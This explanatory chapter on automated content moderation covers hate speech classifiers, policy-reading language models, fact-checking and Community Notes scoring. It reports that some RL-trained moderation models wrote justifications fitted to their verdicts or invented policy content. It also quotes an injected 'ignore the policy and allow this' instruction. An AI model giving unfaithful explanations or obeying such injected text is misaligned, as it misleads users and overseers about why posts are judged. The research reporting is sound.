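In December 2020, Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, gave the right answer in 76.6% of them. The results of individual tests varied enormously:

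| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 100% |
| Harmless swearing | 98.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 18.4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 3.8% |

The average looks respectable partly because 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that labelled every case hateful would have scored 69%. Perspective had learned that swearing is often harmless, but it apparently had not learned that "no" at the start of a sentence can reverse the sentence's meaning.

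Large language models now do much better. Paschalides and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.6 out of 100 on the same cases. They used a measure called macro-F1, which is based on precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 was calculated separately for hateful and harmless posts, and the two scores were averaged. This keeps a classifier from scoring well just by always choosing the more common answer.

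A high average can still hide a weakness, such as the trouble with quoted hate speech that Wang and Song found in one recent model. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one weakness. HateCheck has no images or conversations, and it leaves out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so it cannot show whether a classifier would handle the ironic dentist or the photo of the refugee family.

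The original tests are in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends them to ten other languages, most of which have 27 tests. It omits tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of these languages.

### Why a fixed model ages

Some users alter the spelling of a word or replace it with a harmless one or an emoji, often to avoid moderation. In the 2020 tests, Perspective recognised 98.6% of plain expressions of hatred, but only 68% to 89% of hateful statements with altered spelling, depending on the type of alteration.

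Many language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so an unusual spelling can turn a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. The 2022 version of Perspective instead works from the individual bytes that encode each character, and learns how to group them. Lees and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed the models they compared it with on disguised spellings and emojis.

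This design does not help when users give an ordinary word a new meaning. The word "tourists" is spelled normally, and the older training examples use it only for people on holiday. The developer has to find new examples, have them annotated by people who know the code, and retrain the model. Survivors of sexual violence and people who support each other through suicidal thoughts also use coded words to avoid moderation, so a classifier that treats every such word as a violation will wrongly flag their posts.

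Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a change in the platform's rules, like Meta's in January 2025, can also require new annotations.

Retraining also has a drawback, because the same comment can get a different score afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a widely used set of texts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49%. Jigsaw had updated the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. A publisher that kept its threshold at 0.70 could therefore have started hiding different comments without knowing it.

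### Small trained models and large general ones

A small classifier can do very well on posts like those it was trained on. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, separately on three collections of annotated posts. It scored between 80 and 82 on new posts from the collection it was trained on. GPT-6 Sol, which was given only a written definition of hate speech, scored 68 on one of these collections (comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter) and 78 on another (posts from Twitter and Gab).

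Part of DistilBERT's advantage came from training on labels produced by the same annotation process as the test labels. When the researchers tested it on other collections, its score usually fell sharply. The table gives macro-F1 scores for two sets of texts that people wrote to test or fool classifiers.

| Model | Texts written to fool classifiers | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on similar texts written to fool classifiers | 80.3 | 84.5 |
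| DistilBERT, trained on Twitter and Gab posts | 46.1 | 33.4 |
| DistilBERT, trained on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments | 42.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, given a written definition | 89.7 | 97.6 |

The collections differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so the results do not show which difference lowered performance the most. Some of the test texts may also have been in GPT-6 Sol's training data.

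More varied training data seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a model with 184 million parameters, on 67,000 synthetic examples covering 34 groups. Its average F1 on four outside benchmarks was 77.5%, about one point below Claude Opus 4.6's, a large Anthropic model from earlier in 2026. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a small model achieved about 94% of the performance published for recent moderation systems with base models 100 times the size.

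Small models are also much cheaper. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol typically took 1.4 seconds per text and cost $1.18 per thousand texts, or about $1.2 million for a billion posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna took 0.8 seconds per text, would cost $120,000 for a billion posts, and scored almost the same on HateCheck.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares small trained models with large ones on general tasks such as sorting news articles. In one comparison, the small models cost $6 to $10 per million requests and the large ones $276 to $1,272. The small models were also roughly three to ten times faster on one task. If small hate speech classifiers cost the same to run, classifying a billion posts would cost at most about $10,000, excluding annotation and retraining.

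A platform can also combine the two. Paschalides and colleagues used a fast model called Laya, which took 0.05 seconds per text, and sent the texts it was least confident about to GPT-6 Sol. This improved the results on all three datasets they tried. The method depends on the fast model having low confidence when it is wrong, but a classifier may confidently label a text harmless when the text uses a new code word that was not in its training data.

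## How does a language model apply a written policy?

In policy-based moderation, a language model receives a written rule together with a post and judges the post against it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, set out the task formally. The platform joins an instruction I, a policy P and the content C into one prompt, q. The model estimates the probability that C violates P, and the platform acts if this reaches a threshold, τ:

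q = (I, P, C)

act if Pr(C violates P | q) ≥ τ

To choose τ, the platform tries different values on posts whose correct verdicts it already knows.

The prompt can also contain information that Perspective never receives. Meta's template can include the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. A biography might show that the author of "Morning, cripples!" is disabled herself.

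A trained classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so a new rule can require new annotations. In policy-based moderation, the language model is given the policy in its prompt. If a platform stops banning the phrase "I can't stand", an employee deletes it from the list of banned phrases in the prompt, and the model applies the revised list to the next post. The platform still needs some annotated posts to check that the model applies the new text as intended.

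### One post, two policies

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) describes an experiment for which three researchers at eBay wrote two hate speech policies, one permissive and one strict. Under the permissive policy, a moderator removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. Crude posts stay up, and so do slurs without dehumanising intent. Under the strict policy, a moderator removes slurs, derogatory language and anything that could seem disrespectful to a person or group, "regardless of intent". Doubtful cases are removed too.

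A model that follows each text faithfully should judge these three invented posts as follows:

| Post | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Methodists can't dance and their coffee is dreadful." | Leave up | Remove |
| "Methodists are vermin." | Remove | Remove |
| "A man on the bus called me Methodist scum." | Leave up | Remove |

For the first post, the same model might return a score of 0.03 under the permissive policy and 0.92 under the strict one. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform would leave the joke up in the first case and remove it in the second.

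The third post shows that a model can follow a policy correctly and still produce a bad result. Its author is reporting abuse, but the strict policy makes no exception for quotation. Adding one would fix the problem without retraining the model.

### Writing a policy for a model

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) is named after the practice of putting moderation guidelines directly into a model's prompt. The researchers, who work at Spotify, point out that annotators used to try out the guidelines on difficult cases and tell the policy's writers where the wording was unclear, as well as supplying training data. A large set of annotations also evened out some individual mistakes. Without that set, the prompt has to convey everything the policy's writers meant.

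To test how much a policy's wording matters, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had already sorted into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. They reworded the policy in several ways while trying to keep its meaning the same. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest.

Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that compared only the averages would miss that some users get a different decision depending on the version.

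When the researchers added facts and examples to the policy, accuracy rose on average, though not equally in every category. The poor result for the wordy version therefore does not mean that policies should be short. Extra words seem to help if they settle cases that the shorter text left open.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged each one themselves. They gave several models different amounts of policy text. Definitions of the categories took 242 words, the principles behind them another 1,574, and detailed rules with exceptions another 1,198. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules cut the number of flagged posts by roughly half.

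With the full text, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the violations in a random sample of 1,000 posts, with a precision of 55%. Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, caught 12% with no false positives. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so classifying a few posts differently would change these figures noticeably. The researchers labeled the posts themselves, without access to the unpublished rules that Bluesky's human moderators follow.

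Meta's policies are more than 26,000 words long, almost nine times as long as Bluesky's. A model may not use all of a long text. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated, it cited only half of the 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

Another risk is that policy writers will favour rules a model can apply easily. Palla and colleagues fear that platforms will replace context-dependent rules with simpler ones, and that policies will become more alike across communities. They recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a wrong verdict came from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both.

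*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to communities whose members write and enforce their own rules. Volunteers who discuss a difficult post learn where a rule fails and can then revise it. If a model takes over enforcement, they lose that experience. Volunteers may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, which prevents other members from reading the rules the model actually applies.

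The essay concludes that models should only assist human decisions, partly because they cannot take responsibility for their own. On its own, that reason would also rule out automatic removal by hash matching, yet few people would want a person to approve every removal of a known abuse video. The point about lost discussion is stronger because it applies specifically to judgements about meaning, but the essay has no experiment showing how large that loss would be.

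### When a model does not follow the policy

Neumann and colleagues also note that a model may receive instructions other than the moderation policy. A company that runs a model for others can add its own instructions, which take priority over the customer's. Training may also have given the model tendencies that conflict with the policy.

Barreto and colleagues tested for such habits in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, run without any hidden instructions. They first asked each model to remove or allow 500 posts from a hate speech dataset and 500 health claims without a policy. Then they supplied a permissive or a strict policy and counted how often the model reversed its first decision. With the permissive hate speech policy, Llama reversed 51% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73%. The researchers call the failure to reverse a decision "alignment inertia".

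These figures overstate how often the models ignored the policy, because the test counts every decision that a model did not reverse as a failure. Even the permissive policy requires the removal of dehumanising posts, so a model that keeps removing them is applying it correctly. The fairest test uses only the posts that the dataset classes as merely offensive, which the permissive policy allows according to the researchers' answer key. Llama still removed 33% of the offensive posts it had removed at first, and Mistral 18%, so both models did ignore the policy quite often.

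The strict policy on health claims requires a model to remove any claim without clear support from mainstream medicine. Under this policy, Llama still allowed 83% of the false claims it had allowed at first, while Mistral still allowed only 17% of the false claims it had allowed. Llama may tend to keep its initial decisions, or it may have failed to identify the claims as false. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

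The researchers also trained the models on examples judged under the new policies, and report that this often made inertia worse. For Llama and the strict hate speech policy, the share of reversed decisions fell from 48% to 21%. But most of that drop was an improvement, because it came from inoffensive posts, which should stay up under both policies according to the answer key. Before the extra training, Llama removed 37% of the inoffensive posts it had previously allowed when given the strict policy. Afterwards it removed only 5%.

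Safety training can make a model harder to adapt to a different policy. Meta trained Llama Guard 4, a version of its general model Llama 4 Scout, to recognise a fixed list of harms. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.14 for Llama Guard 4 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, without the safety training, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

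One way to get a language model to follow the text of a policy is to train it on policies that contradict each other. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, wrote policies for seven subjects, including hate speech and harassment, and varied how much each one prohibited. The same post could then be a violation in one training example and acceptable in the next, so a model that relied on a general sense of what looks hateful would often be wrong.

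This method needs policies that different readers apply in the same way. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. They ran both versions through an automated moderation tool, examined the posts that received different verdicts, and revised the policy until both versions almost always produced the same verdict. They avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which excludes most misinformation and some of the hardest hate speech cases.

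The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. It scored an F1 of 91% on the researchers' own hate speech test, compared with 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On an outside dataset, the two models tied at 84%. The outside result is better evidence, because the researchers produced the answers for their own test the same way they produced CoPE's training data.

### Training on a few hundred expert decisions

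A platform can also train a model to apply one policy especially well, but the expert judgements this requires are scarce. At Meta, the people who write a policy first judge a few hundred examples. It then takes a couple of months to train expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred judgements a week.

Liu and colleagues looked for a way to use fewer of these judgements. In ordinary supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example answers. The Meta researchers instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. For each answer i, they calculated an advantage from its reward R, the average reward μ and the standard deviation σ of the rewards:

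advantage = (R_i − μ) / σ

Suppose the model answers eight times and is right twice, and each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

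A model trained in this way on a few hundred examples often matched or outperformed one given supervised training on tens of thousands. The researchers used 661 examples for one task and 200 for another. They also asked a model about each of 677 examples six times and kept only the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for training on all 677.

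This result matters for rules that change often, because experts could produce a few hundred new judgements in a week or two. But it comes from Meta's own data, and Meta does not name the three tasks, which may not include hate speech or misinformation. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than OpenAI's policy-reading model. The two findings are compatible, because Meta gave its models some training on each task, while OpenAI was describing a model that is given only the policy.

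### Explanations that fit the answer

Meta's models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, a short explanation earned the same reward as a careful one, so the explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some became little more than the word "true" or "false".

The explanations also contained fewer factual errors, but only because they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. The researchers found the models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected answer. Supervised training beforehand kept the explanations orderly, but they then contained more claims that neither the post nor the policy supported.

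To counter this, Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to rewards for a correct verdict, the right format, a suitable length and sound reasoning. Another language model or a human annotator assessed the reasoning against a checklist. On one task, F1 was 0.61 for one model and 0.60 for another, up from 0.49 and 0.47 with rewards for only the verdict and format, but the margins of error were wide.

A checklist can show that an explanation agrees with the policy, but not that the explanation produced the verdict. OpenAI did not train its policy-reading models to write any particular kind of reasoning. As a result, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the reasoning can include invented content that does not match the policy the model received. A platform that copies such an explanation into a notice could give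 the user a reason that is not in its rules.

### Why scores near 0 and 1 are a problem

Reasoning before giving a verdict also distorts the score. The explanation usually states the conclusion already, so the model assigns almost all the probability to one verdict. The score then reflects how well the verdict follows from the explanation, and is a poor measure of how likely the post is to break the policy. In Meta's tests, most scores bunched near 0 or 1.

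This makes thresholds much less useful. If a platform reserves human review and demotion for middling scores, but every score is 0.01 or 0.99, it will never use either and will treat doubtful cases the same as clear ones.

The platform also can't make its removals more accurate by raising the threshold. Suppose 800 violations and 400 harmless posts all score 0.99. Precision is 67% at any threshold between 0.01 and 0.99, and above 0.99, it removes nothing.

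One measure of a moderation system is recall at 90% precision, the largest share of violations it can catch while nine out of ten of its removals are right. On one of Meta's tasks, a language model's recall by this measure was only 0.05. Researchers then changed the prompt so that the model gave a first decision, answered specific questions about the evidence (such as whether the post contained a web address) and gave a final decision. Using the score from the final decision raised recall to 0.59.

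With the changed prompt, the model would catch 590 of every 1,000 violations instead of 50, but it would also make about 66 wrong removals instead of 6. The gain is large, but it was reported for only one task, and 410 of the 1,000 violations would still stay up.

They also had the model judge the same post several times and averaged the scores. If three explanations lead to a score of 0.99 and a fourth to 0.01, the average is 0.745, which correctly reflects some doubt. On another task, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by only 0.03 to 0.05, and more than four attempts brought no further improvement. Each extra attempt also adds to the cost.

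### Judging by precedent

A platform can also show a model earlier decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on their set of Bluesky posts. On the random sample, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.59 with typical examples of each violation and 0.60 with the full written policy. But the examples made the prompts much longer, so the whole test cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

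Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, avoid long prompts by letting the precedents decide. Their system, which they developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the new post and copies out the phrases most likely to matter.
2. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of posts that people have already judged.
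4. Each case that is similar enough casts one vote for its own verdict, and the verdict with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The platform changes the policy by changing the verdicts on the affected cases. The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts that may stir up hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. The revised policy exempted some posts, such as those about the pain of missing someone, and changed the correct answer for 10,000 of the 50,000. The table shows precision averaged over the four levels.

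| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the policy, without examples | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% |

CaseLaw performed best after the change, but the verdicts on its stored cases had been revised. The full library holds 40,000 cases, so if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of them needed a new verdict. Revising those takes far more work than editing a paragraph of a written policy. With only 1,000 cases, the system's average F1 was 64%, compared with 84% for the full library. A smaller platform might therefore do better with a written policy.

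The library also has to be balanced. When the most common verdict had eight times as many cases as the rarest, average F1 fell to 69%, because common verdicts got more votes just by having more cases. The Bluesky test may have had a similar problem. Models given the most similar past violations flagged too many posts, perhaps because the acceptable examples came from established organisations and were nothing like the post being judged.

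An advantage of precedents is that a platform can show which earlier cases decided the outcome, because the votes of those cases produce the verdict. A language model may instead write an explanation to fit its verdict.

### Models that platforms can run themselves

Platforms can run several policy-reading models on their own computers. They differ mainly in whether they explain a verdict and whether they return a graded score.

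| Model | What it accepts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | A written policy and text | A verdict and its reasoning |
| CoPE (Zentropi, 2025) | A written policy and text | 1 or 0 |
| Shieldstral (Mistral, 2026) | A question about a policy, with text or images | Yes or no, and a graded score |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (Nvidia, 2026) | A custom policy, with text or images | A verdict, with optional categories and reasoning |

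*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a fast mode for screening large numbers of posts and a slower one that explains each decision. Shieldstral answers without an explanation, and its score comes from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

A small model that accepts any policy may not apply it well. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report that their 3-billion-parameter model can match or outperform much larger models that have fixed categories. But Majumdar and colleagues found that it flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts, although human annotators judged only 2.7% to be violations. It caught 96% of the violations, but 93% of the posts it flagged were harmless.

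OpenAI tested the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts. This score depends heavily on the number of policies, which OpenAI's report does not give. A model could get the same score while being right 95% of the time on each policy, if there were 15 policies and its errors were unrelated.

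Policy-reading models also have a weakness that older classifiers lack. They follow written instructions, so they may obey one that a user puts in a post, such as "ignore the policy and allow this". OpenAI tested its models in a chat setting with messages designed to make them disobey an earlier instruction. These messages failed 73% of the time against the larger model and 51% of the time against the smaller one.

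Computing power is a further limit. For its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content a policy-reading model examines. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total computing power in some recent launches.

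## How can a system detect misinformation when the text alone does not show it?

A language model can compare a post with a written policy, but a policy against false claims does not list the false claims. Suppose a council has voted to close one clinic. One user writes "The council voted 7–4 to close the Elm Street clinic", and another writes "The council voted 7–4 to close the Oak Street clinic". The sentences have the same form and tone, and only the council's records show which is true.

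A classifier trained on true and false posts can score a sentence only by features that accompanied falsehood in its training data, such as capital letters, certain topics or links to certain websites. It may catch crude fabrications, but it can also miss a false story written in the style of a news agency and flag a true one from an excited eyewitness.

A system needs evidence from outside a post to judge whether the post is true. To measure misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback (2026) collected about 3.3 million posts and had professional fact-checkers judge a random sample, weighted towards widely viewed posts. Platforms cannot have people check every post, so they use software to find likely falsehoods and to reuse verdicts that people have already reached.

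### Finding a claim and matching it

The software first has to pick out a statement that can be checked against evidence. In the invented post "Our mayor is a disgrace. She has cut the fire service by 40% since May. Wake up!", only the middle sentence qualifies. A model can learn from examples to select such sentences, but it is likely to miss a claim that the post only implies. A photo of empty supermarket shelves captioned "Week one of the new government" contains no checkable sentence, but it implies that the government caused a shortage, and the photo may be ten years old.

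Claim matching compares a new claim with claims that fact-checkers have already judged. Hash matching can find copies of a picture or video. For text, a model can turn each claim into a list of numbers, as in CaseLaw, and calculate how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A result close to 1 means that the claims are probably about the same thing, and the platform can attach the existing fact-check.

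This method tends to fail when a small difference in wording changes the verdict. If the mayor cut the fire service by 4%, "cut by 40%" is false and "cut by 4%" is true, but the two claims are worded almost identically. A post that repeats the false figure to correct it will also look like a match. A stricter threshold avoids some of these errors but misses paraphrases and translations. Meta applies a fact-checker's rating automatically only to content that its software classifies as identical or nearly identical, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code. No threshold helps with a new claim, because there is nothing to match it with.

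### Clues from sources and sharing

A platform can also consider who posted something and how people responded. Meta uses signals such as user reports of "false information" to choose which posts fact-checkers review, and it restricts accounts that repeatedly share content rated false.

These signals help platforms decide which posts to check first, but they are poor evidence of whether any single post is true. Accounts with bad records sometimes post the truth, respected newspapers sometimes make mistakes, and new accounts have no record. Users may report a claim because they dislike it. A sudden burst of sharing can also follow a true report, such as news of an earthquake.

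### Searching for evidence

A language model can look for evidence itself. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested this on X, where volunteers write and rate short corrections called Community Notes. Their system searched the web and X, checked whether it had found enough evidence, wrote a note with sources and filtered out weak drafts. It could also handle images and videos.

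Volunteers rated the system's notes more highly than notes written by people, especially on health and conspiracy theories. On posts about AI-generated content, it had little or no advantage. Li and Bakker conclude that the system works best where authoritative sources already exist. A health agency may have a page about a vaccine, but there is often no page on whether a video uploaded this morning is synthetic.

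Searching can also give false confidence, because a model may treat five websites that copied the same rumour as five independent sources. The volunteers rated how helpful the notes were, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of accuracy.

### When no evidence exists yet

In the first hours after an attack or a disaster, there may be no reliable source or earlier fact-check to compare a claim with. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, the British think tank Demos found that Community Notes failed to counter the false claims that fuelled riots in the UK in July and August 2024, partly because most users never saw the notes.

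Software can speed up fact-checking even if it cannot determine whether a claim is true. During major news events, Meta uses keywords to group related posts for fact-checkers. X's Community Writer program drafts Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain that the program may not write a note if it cannot find good enough sources. For very new posts, it can try again after 45 minutes.

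Until evidence appears, the platform has to choose between leaving a possible falsehood in circulation and restricting a claim that may turn out to be true.

### Fact-checking at Meta

Meta pays independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. In the EU, where the programme still runs, it works as follows:

1. Meta's software puts suspicious posts on a dashboard, which the company built in 2016. Fact-checkers choose from these posts or find others themselves.
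2. A fact-checker investigates, for example by calling sources or authenticating a picture, and rates the post False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire or True.
3. If the rating is one of the first four, Meta adds a notice with more information. It also warns users who are about to share the post and notifies those who already have.
4. Meta demotes posts rated False, Altered or Partly false, and rejects advertisements that contain such content.
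5. Software finds identical and nearly identical posts and gives them the same notice and demotion.
6. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content lose reach, recommendations and advertising income for a time.

Meta says it "dramatically" reduces the distribution of posts rated False or Altered, and makes a smaller reduction for posts rated Partly false. It gives no percentages, so outsiders cannot tell from the report how many views a post loses because of its rating.

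Matching can apply one fact-check to many pieces of content. In the second half of 2025, Meta put fact-checking labels on more than 17 million pieces of content on Facebook in the EU, based on about 120,000 articles by fact-checkers, or roughly 140 pieces per article. A mistaken rating would spread in the same way, much as one wrong entry in an image bank led to the removal of copies of the Colombian cartoon.

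Meta also reports what percentage of users gave up after trying to share a labelled post. The figure was 50% in Germany and 58% in France. Across EU countries, it ranged from 29% in Romania to 62% in Portugal. Some of these users would have changed their minds without a warning, and Meta gives no comparison with unlabelled posts, so the figures overstate the label's effect by an unknown amount.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Shortly before it closed there in April, Meta's Joel Kaplan wrote that Community Notes would gradually appear in its place "without penalties", the Spanish news agency EFE reported.

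The programme continues elsewhere. Meta's report lists partners for every EU country except Malta, and the news agency AFP is a partner in most of these countries. The report was part of the first round since the disinformation code came under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*. Meta says in the report that it is still considering changes to its EU practices, such as introducing Community Notes. According to press reports cited by the Oversight Board, Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 with less money.

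### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

X began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note on a post, and other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then looks for notes that contributors who usually disagree with one another find helpful, rather than simply counting the ratings. This approach is known as bridging.

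The algorithm predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is higher for a lenient rater.
- i_n is the note's intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

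The algorithm estimates the viewpoint factors from past ratings, without data on raters' politics, although on X the factors correspond closely to political leaning. The thresholds come from *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method. X shows a note if its helpfulness score, i_n, is at least 0.40 and marks it as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

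For example, suppose that μ is 0.3 and every rater's intercept is 0. Ninety raters have a viewpoint factor of +1, and ten have a factor of −1. All 90 in the larger camp rate a partisan note as helpful, and all ten in the smaller camp rate it as not helpful. The best-fitting values solve two equations:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. The algorithm attributes much of the support to shared viewpoint, and the note's intercept stays below 0.40. Now suppose 80% of each camp finds another note helpful. Both equations then have 0.8 on the right-hand side, so i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.

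| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp, rating it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Smaller camp, rating it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All raters, rating it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint factor (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's intercept (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

The partisan note would win a simple vote, but X shows only the bridging note. A thousand more supporters from the larger camp would not change the result. The partisan note would need at least four of the ten opponents to find it helpful, which would raise its intercept to 0.40.

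This example leaves out the algorithm's penalty on large values, which limits how much it infers from a few ratings. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty has a weight of 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoint factors, so explaining support by a note's general helpfulness is penalised five times as heavily as explaining it by the note's viewpoint.

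The difference matters most when only one camp has rated a note. If all 90 raters in the larger camp approve and nobody else rates it, the ratings show only that i_n + f_n is about 0.7. Of the many pairs of values that fit, the one with the smallest penalty is an intercept of about 0.12 and a viewpoint factor of about 0.58. That intercept is too low for X to show the note. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

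X publishes the algorithm and the data, so outsiders can check how the system reached a result. *Request a Note* (2025) describes a reproduction in which 99.7% of the notes received the same status as on X. Outsiders cannot check Meta's demotion of a fact-checked post this way.

But a note that both camps accept can still be false if they share the same mistake, and a correct note fails if one camp refuses to accept it. The results so far are encouraging on at least one subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate.

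The algorithm also represents each rater's viewpoint with a single number. X does this "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as the data grow, according to its documentation as quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A single number may work well enough for American party politics. But in a country also divided by religion and language, raters from opposing parties who belong to the same religious or linguistic majority could agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the algorithm could treat their agreement as bridging.

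### What notes do on Meta's platforms

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a note can have up to 500 characters and must include a link to a source. Contributors who normally disagree have to agree that it is helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* sets out several differences from the company's fact-checking programme:

| | Fact-check label | Community note |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Certified fact-checking organisations | Contributors who usually disagree |
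| Reach of the post | Reduced for the more serious ratings | Unchanged |
| Copies of the post | Software adds the label automatically | Contributors decide whether to add the note |
| Repeat sharers | Restricted for a time | No penalty |

The extra vote on copies guards against wrong matches, but it takes time. Mündges (2026) writes in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that every copy has to go through the whole process again, but Meta's rules allow one note to cover nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree.

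### Speed and coverage

Notes are often late. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, told the Oversight Board that a note on X takes an average of 14 days to appear, by which time most people have already seen the post. The network's members compete with notes for Meta's support, so they have a stake in the matter, and a few very slow notes can inflate an average. But even a one-day delay may be too long for a post that spreads within hours.

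Community Notes also appear on few fact-checked posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

Meta told Mantzarlis that it now adds notes to twice as many US posts per day as it used to label through fact-checking, and that its programme needs time to become established. Both sets of figures can be right if contributors write many notes on subjects that professional fact-checkers do not cover. In that case, the number of posts with notes is a poor measure of whether the most harmful claims are corrected.

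Mündges compares the 50,000 notes that Meta had published in the United States in a year and a half with the 49 million pieces of content it labelled in the EU in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because each note is counted once even if it appears on several posts, while the EU figure counts every labelled post, including copies.

### Effects on resharing

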